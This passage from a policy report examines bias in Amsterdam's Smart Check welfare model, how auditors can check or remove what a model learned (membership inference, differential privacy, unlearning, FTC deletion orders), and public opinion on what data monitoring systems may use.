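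The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and Lighthouse Reports calculated that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the pilot that November.

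Chance may explain part of the reversal in such a small pilot. The city didn't run a version with the sensitive variables on the same applicants, so nobody knows whether leaving those variables out helped. Amsterdam's caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, so ending the pilot returned applicants to a process with a similar bias. The pilot does establish that a model can treat groups unequally without receiving any variable that names them.

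### Why auditors need the sensitive data

Amsterdam could detect these biases only because it knew each applicant's nationality and sex. Smart Check's first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which suggests bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, so a flag was weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant. If the city had deleted the nationality data to protect foreigners, the model would have kept flagging them and nobody could have measured the difference.

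An audit can also miss any group the auditors don't think to check. The city never tested whether Smart Check treated parents differently. Lighthouse did, and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people. The reweighting had widened that gap. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, pointed out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. An agency therefore needs to keep testing a system while it is in use.

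One solution is to keep sensitive data in a separate file that auditors can use but the model can't. The EU's AI Act lets developers use special category data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. But a file listing everybody's religion or ethnicity is dangerous in itself, particularly if the government later turns against one of those groups. A statistics office could hold the file, or auditors could survey a random sample of applicants instead.

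Outside auditors don't always need the records. Amsterdam ran Lighthouse's tests on its own computers and returned only totals, which protected the applicants but required Lighthouse's journalists to trust the city's numbers. Rotterdam had refused to hand over its training data, then accidentally included it in the code behind some charts.

### Models that never trained on a person's data

A ministry could paste an official's emails into a general-purpose language model and ask whether he sounds disloyal. A ban on training wouldn't prevent this or stop agencies from searching purchased data. Staab and colleagues explain that memorisation endangers only people whose data were used in training, but a model can draw inferences from any text it is given. They checked that the models hadn't memorised the Reddit profiles. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) adds that public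 bodies create privacy risks this way even without training a model, because prompts, uploaded documents and conversation logs can all contain sensitive information.

A training ban still prevents a model from memorising someone's records and repeating them to a stranger, which researchers have shown language models can do. It also matters more for traces other than text. General models have learned from huge numbers of posts in which people mention their age or politics, so they can interpret a new person's posts without further training. They have had much less chance to learn which patterns in phone locations go with bribery, and a developer who wanted to find those patterns would need labelled location trails. But an agency could still ask a general model to search a trail for something simple, such as nights at a contractor's house.

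For emails, posts and chat logs, the protection therefore has to come mainly from limits on how agencies use a model, such as whose records they may submit to it and what they may ask about them. These limits are also easier to check, because a system can log every question for an inspector to read, whereas training combines millions of records into one set of weights. But both Europol's database and the Metropolitan Police's new system lacked adequate logs.

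### Checking what went into a model

The simplest way to enforce a training ban is to make developers keep a list of the files they used, with a digital fingerprint of each one that changes if anybody alters the file. An auditor can then confirm that the listed files contain no browsing histories, but can't tell from the list whether the developer used other files too. To check that, the auditor would have to watch the training, or repeat it and see whether it produces the same model.

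Repeating the training would be cheap for a formula like MARA's and extremely expensive for a large language model. The developer must also have kept the original code, settings and random choices. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse, it couldn't reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets. Amsterdam was far more open and careful than most agencies would be. Auditors also need evidence of what developers did with their tools. Rotterdam's code included a script for detecting bias, but the city confirmed that it hadn't used the script.

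An outsider without the developer's files can use a membership inference test to look for signs that a particular record was in the training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security study, summarises the main methods. In one, the tester trains imitation models on known data to learn how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and other records. In another, the tester compares a record's score from the model being tested with its scores from models trained with and without that record. For language models, the tester can check the words the model rates least likely in a passage. If even those words are fairly predictable to the model, it may have been trained on the passage.

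A positive result from a test of whether a record was used in training is only statistical evidence, and a negative result doesn't show that the developer left the record out. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) found that in most settings these tests barely beat guessing on large language models, partly because the models train on so much text that any single passage has little effect.

Planted records would give stronger evidence that a model was trained on a police database. An oversight body could write 1,000 invented complaint files, choose one at random and add it to the database. If a test later ranked that file as the most likely of the 1,000 to have been in the model's training data, the chance of that result would be one in 1,000 for a model that had never been trained on the database. The file has to be planted before training, and the police would need some way to avoid acting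 on it.

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one person. During training, the developer caps each person's influence on the weights and adds random noise. In its basic form, the method guarantees that for any possible result

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

where P is the probability and ε is a number that the developer chooses. With ε = 0.1, her data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which guarantees very little. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little unless the developer also states ε and whether it covers all of a person's records or only one of them.

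Differential privacy is the only method here that has a mathematical proof about what the model can reveal, if the developer implements it correctly. But it doesn't keep anyone's data out of training, and it doesn't protect groups. In the city with the religious group, adding or removing one resident would hardly change the 61%. A differentially private model could still learn to treat visits to the district as suspicious. The added noise also tends to hide rare patterns, which is a particular problem for detecting corruption.

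### Removing what a model has learned

A developer that has already trained a model on forbidden data can retrain it from scratch without them. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. To remove one person's data, it retrains only the model that used them, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The developer has to plan for this from the beginning, and each small model has less data to learn from.

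Other unlearning methods adjust the finished model to behave as if it had never trained on the data. They are faster, but it is hard to confirm that they worked. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied methods designed to preserve a language model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after the researchers compressed the weights, which developers routinely do to save memory. A regulator that tested only the uncompressed model would have missed most of what remained.

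Regulators can avoid this problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. In 2019, the FTC told Cambridge Analytica to destroy any algorithms or equations that came even partly from the Facebook data (Locke Lord, 2024). In 2021, it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete within 90 days any models it had developed with illegally collected user data. The company reported the following January that it had done so (Mintz, 2024).

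The FTC has since required the same in several other settlements, including one with Avast over browsing histories. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC's settlement with Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, covered models, although algorithms weren't the real issue. In December 2023 the FTC announced a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The Rite Aid case comes closest to involving a monitoring system, because the complaint was largely about how the company used its software.

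Deleting a model removes everything it learned, including patterns about people who weren't in the data. However, regulators rely heavily on the company to report that it has destroyed every copy. According to LexBlog, a large company can gather new data and build a replacement within days or weeks. The FTC regulates businesses, so it could order a software supplier to delete a model, but it couldn't order the FBI to do so.

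European regulators have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board explained in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators can order a developer to erase some or all of an unlawfully used dataset, or the model itself, if that is proportionate. An organisation that acquires a model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by finding out whether a court or regulator has found a violation. A police force couldn't safely ignore such a finding about its supplier.

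The Board made an exception for anonymous models. If the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from a model is insignificant, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later operation. The developer has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, not just claim it.

That exception makes sense if the only danger is a leak, but it could defeat a ban on training for monitoring. MARA's formula consists of 33 numbers, and probably no one could recover a particular official's record from them. An agency could train such a formula on forbidden data, show that it was anonymous and keep using it. A regulator could still punish the original training, and the agency would need a legal ground for each new person it scored. But the agency would still be scoring officials with a formula it was never allowed to make. A limit on the purposes for which the model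 may be used would deal with this better than a test of whether it leaks.

### Data that only one model can read

Instead of checking models afterwards, a data holder could try to release data that only one model can use. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-Only-One*, do this by exploiting the first step of a neural network, which multiplies the input x by a table of weights W. They add a disturbance d to the input, chosen so that W × d is close to zero. Then

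W × (x + d) = W × x + W × d ≈ W × x

so the authorised model gets almost the same result as before. Another model has different weights, and for it the disturbance ruins the input. In a test on photographs, the authorised model's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while the other models dropped to about 0.1%. The recoded pictures also withstood the researchers' attempts to reconstruct them or to retrain another model to read them.

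A hospital could use this recoding to share scans with one diagnostic model without making them useful to other models. But it would need access to that model's weights, which many companies keep secret. Wang and colleagues also stress that the recoding isn't true encryption, so it offers less certain protection against a determined attacker. It can't protect the original files or copies already taken. Above all, it controls which model can read the data, but not what the model's owner asks. If the authorised model is a general one, a clerk allowed to use it to summarise complaints against the police could also ask it which complainants are likely to join a protest.

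## What do people think should be off limits?

Five years after Köbis, Starke and Rahwan called for a public discussion of these limits, no published study appears to have asked people to judge browsing histories, location trails, wristband data and other traces one by one for use in a system that looks for corrupt officials. *Algorithms against corruption* (Starke, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), the closest experiment by any of the three, tested with 1,331 participants how a bot should word its posts about corruption to get people to act, but not which data the bot may use.

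The available evidence comes from related questions, such as whether the FBI may learn where someone has been or whether police may use AI. Most of it concerns monitoring citizens.

### Who is watching, and what they want to know

Many of these studies use factorial vignettes. The researchers show each person a series of short scenarios and vary several details at random, which lets them estimate how much each detail matters.

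In *What Is It About Location?*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) used this method with about 1,400 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Each person rated 30 scenarios on a slider from −100 ("Definitely Not OK") to +100 ("Definitely OK"). In the simplest version, somebody obtained location data from a source such as a licence-plate reader to find out whether a person had been at a certain place. A second version added how long the tracking lasted. A third also stated what the watcher wanted to infer, such as whether a person seen at a liquor store had a drinking problem.

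In the simplest version, people rated the FBI 46 points higher than a commercial service such as Yelp. In the third version, the FBI's lead was only 10 points. If each kind of watcher appeared equally often, the published results imply roughly these average ratings:

| What the scenario stated | FBI | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher, source and place | −3 | −49 |
| The same, plus duration | −14 | −47 |
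| The same, plus duration and inference | −41 | −51 |

Different people rated each version, so the small differences mean little, but the FBI's rating fell by 38 points while the company's hardly moved. People were close to neutral about the FBI knowing where someone had been, but strongly opposed it using that information to judge what the person was like. Monitoring systems exist to make such judgments, so a poll about "location data" alone probably overstates support for them.

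Some results don't fit the usual ideas about sensitive data. Checking whether someone had visited a medical clinic was no less acceptable than checking for a restaurant visit, but checking for a visit to a voting site lowered acceptability by 14 points in the simplest version. Data from a fitness app rated 8 points below geotagged social media posts.

Precision mattered little in a pilot study, where replacing GPS data with just the name of the city raised ratings by only 8 points. *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer preference for less precise data among 1,405 Americans. They were particularly uncomfortable with detailed movements, such as the routes they often travel, and more comfortable with approximate home and work locations. The study illustrated each kind of data with a map, which may have made the difference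 easier to see.

How comfortable people feel about data is a poor guide to whether it can identify them. Home and work locations can be enough to identify the person behind a location trail, even though they may seem harmless.

### Why a ranking of data types doesn't travel

Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, surveyed 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022. Respondents rated how acceptable it was for researchers or public agencies to use four types of data for research or planning. The type of data affected ratings more than who received it or how people could refuse. Health data was the most acceptable overall, though British respondents rated household energy data about as highly. Location data was less acceptable and social media data the least, although respondents always saw the social media scenario last, which may have lowered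 its ratings.

This is nearly the reverse of the legal ranking, in which health data gets special protection and energy use doesn't. This is probably because Gerdon's scenarios used health data for purposes such as studying disease, which is close to why doctors collect it. People who accept that could still object to a police force using the same records to predict violence. *Measuring Privacy* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2015) similarly found that how sensitive people consider information depends heavily on its context and use. Any list of forbidden traces based on surveys would therefore need to specify the use as well as the data.

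Gerdon also found little difference between asking people's permission first and letting them opt out. But every scenario assumed that people knew about the use and could refuse, so this doesn't mean they are indifferent to consent.

### Finding offenders and predicting them

Köbis and colleagues raised the question of whether people would accept the use of a digital trace to detect corruption but not to predict it. The closest answer comes from a poll about ordinary policing in London. Public First surveyed 1,041 adults in June 2026 for the Police Foundation, a think tank, and weighted the results to match the city's population (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for the Police Foundation*).

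The Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents supported police using information they already hold to identify offenders, and 82% supported connecting information across police systems. At least 60% supported almost every specific use of AI in the poll. Predicting which individuals will offend was one of only three uses without majority support, and more 18- to 24-year-olds opposed it (38%) than supported it (35%).

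Londoners seem to distinguish detection from prediction. They seem to care much less about purpose limitation, since connecting police systems often means using records for something new. But respondents weren't told in the headline questions that those systems also hold records of victims and witnesses, and they might have answered differently if they had been.

Only 33% supported police using AI "generally", while 40% opposed it, according to figures Jaffer cited in a report on the London Assembly's hearing on police AI on 2 December 2026. At the hearing, Anna Cardoso of Liberty said that trust in police AI is "downstream" of trust in the police. She argued that freedom of information requests weren't revealing enough about how forces use AI. In 2023, all 43 forces in England and Wales had signed up to a standard for publishing details of their algorithms, but she said very few were following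 it.

The poll partly supports her. Green voters were the only political group in which more people distrusted the Metropolitan Police than trusted it, and they also narrowly opposed predicting individual offending. But young people doubted AI in general more than they doubted this use of it, so distrust of the police can't be the whole explanation.

In the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026), most of the 36 Londoners in three groups leaned towards accepting surveillance if it made them safer, but their support narrowed when they discussed keeping data indefinitely or using a system beyond its original purpose. Many trusted private companies less than public bodies to handle data. One participant worried that a future government might use the data to treat people differently because of their race or beliefs.

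### Officials as the people being watched

Surveys seldom ask people to compare officials with citizens. In late 2014 and early 2015, the Pew Research Center asked 475 American adults about both. 60% thought it acceptable for their government to monitor the communications of American leaders, while 57% thought it unacceptable to monitor those of ordinary citizens. This fits the argument that people with power have a weaker claim to privacy. But the survey is small and old, and "leaders" probably made people think of presidents rather than lower-level officials such as permit clerks.

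Londoners see a need for better checks on the powerful. When MOPAC, the mayor's policing office, surveyed them between April and June 2026, only 35% thought the Metropolitan Police dealt effectively with crimes by high-profile people such as celebrities or politicians. MOPAC didn't ask which data the police should use to do better.

There is little evidence of what officials would accept, apart from objections by unions such as the Metropolitan Police Federation. When Pew surveyed nearly 8,000 American police officers in 2016, 66% favoured body cameras, compared with 93% of the public. But Pew asked about cameras, not software that scores every conversation. Köbis and colleagues suggested that officials who feel constantly watched might work less, lose trust in their employer or leave. Any of these could do the public more harm than catching a few extra bribe-takers would do good, so the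 possibility should be tested properly.

Bottom-up monitoring may also be less popular than its supporters expect. In one London focus group, a driver had received penalty points after a cyclist filmed her using her phone in stationary traffic. At least half the group thought the public shouldn't have an unrestricted role in gathering evidence for the police. They were discussing citizens filming each other, and might be more sympathetic to someone filming an officer.

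### Countries and groups

Genia Kostka and colleagues surveyed people in four countries about facial recognition in 2019. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 67% of respondents accepted it in China, 50% in the United States, 48% in the United Kingdom and 38% in Germany. Some Chinese respondents may have felt less free to object. Germans were also the least accepting in Gerdon's study, which involved different data and uses.

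National culture doesn't explain these differences well. Gerdon expected that people in more individualist countries might want more control over their data, but Britain, the most individualist of the three by a standard index, was the most accepting. Trust seems to matter more. Gerdon found that people accepted a data use more readily when they trusted the recipient, and Martin and Nissenbaum found that more trusting people gave higher ratings overall.

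People can also accept a technology without trusting the government to use it. In a representative 2020 survey of Americans, less than a quarter of respondents trusted the government's use of facial recognition.

Differences within a country may matter more for deciding what should be off limits, because monitoring affects some groups much more than others. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), which covered the Pittsburgh area, found more concern about algorithms in criminal justice and social services than in transport. Traditionally marginalised groups expressed more concern about government algorithms than others did. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of a predictive policing tool, one interviewee wanted nobody to use the tool because people who looked like them would bear the consequences.

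In a poll, a majority can easily outvote the people most affected. Suppose an algorithm sends police patrols mainly to districts where a tenth of a city's residents live, and only 20% of those residents support the system. If 76% of everyone else supports it, a citywide poll will still show about 70% support.

People may also misjudge what those most affected would accept. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (2025), Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept less accurate welfare decisions in return for faster ones. Claimants were less willing than others to accept AI, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness even when they could earn money by guessing correctly.

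*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports a Finnish survey on screening air passengers. Respondents were told that software had flagged 200 people, and they weighed security against privacy for a given number of false positives. They accepted even very high numbers of false positives. Finns trust their institutions more than most people do, but it is also easy to accept false positives when you expect other people to be the ones flagged.

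### What an answer is worth

The same public can appear supportive or fearful depending on how a poll words its questions. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that 64% of Britons supported 40 new facial recognition vans to find wanted criminals, and 17% opposed them. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports a separate Opinium poll in which more than three in five feared that the technology would wrongly implicate them, and almost 60% saw it as a step towards a surveillance state. These findings are compatible, since someone can want the vans and still fear a mistake, but ministers and campaigners are each likely to quote only the poll that supports their case.

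Even the choice of pronoun affects people's answers. In Martin and Nissenbaum's pilot, people rated scenarios about "you" at −35 on average, and scenarios about "a person" at −27. Respondents to the London poll chose between police using AI more, if it helped them process information faster, and police processing information more slowly. Unsurprisingly, only 23% chose slower. A fairer question would have mentioned the possible downsides of faster processing.

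Many people also answer without knowing much about the systems. Only 8% of respondents in Allegheny County had heard of a public algorithm their local governments used, although several were in operation. Some Londoners in the focus groups didn't realise that police delete the face scans of people who aren't on a watchlist. Better information might therefore increase support in some cases and reduce it in others.

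Opinion also changes with events. *Individual Acceptance of Using Health Data for Private and Public Benefit* compares German surveys from July 2019 and April 2020. Acceptance of using health data to fight an outbreak rose notably after one began, while acceptance of several other uses barely changed. A law based on opinion just after a bribery scandal might allow searches that most people would reject a few years later.

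Another objection is that people's behaviour contradicts their answers. In a 2014 experiment that Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported in 2017, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave away their friends' email addresses for a free pizza, largely regardless of how much they said they valued privacy. Martin and Nissenbaum reply that people often don't know how companies will use their data, so handing it over doesn't show that they accept those uses. This is convincing for a weather app that secretly sells locations, but less so for the students, who knew what they were giving away. Still, trading an email address for pizza is weak evidence of whether someone would let the police train a model on their searches. The fall in sensitive searches after Snowden's disclosures suggests that people do care about that kind of use.

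### What citizens decide after discussing it

Citizens' juries address some of these problems by giving a small, varied group of people time to question experts and argue with one another. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 people as the Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider technologies such as facial recognition. They recommended stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for the technology, but didn't call for a complete ban.

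Köbis and colleagues also ask whether people would accept a more accurate algorithm that nobody can explain. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described in 2021 how two English juries considered this question. Jurors preferred accuracy for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy for choosing job applicants or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. An official whom a model flags as corrupt is more like the offender than the patient, because she needs to know the reasons before she can answer them.

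These juries put more thought into their answers than most poll respondents can, but each had only 18 members, and a group that small may include no one the police often stop. An organiser could recruit such people, along with a few officials, and show them how many innocent people each additional trace would spare or expose.
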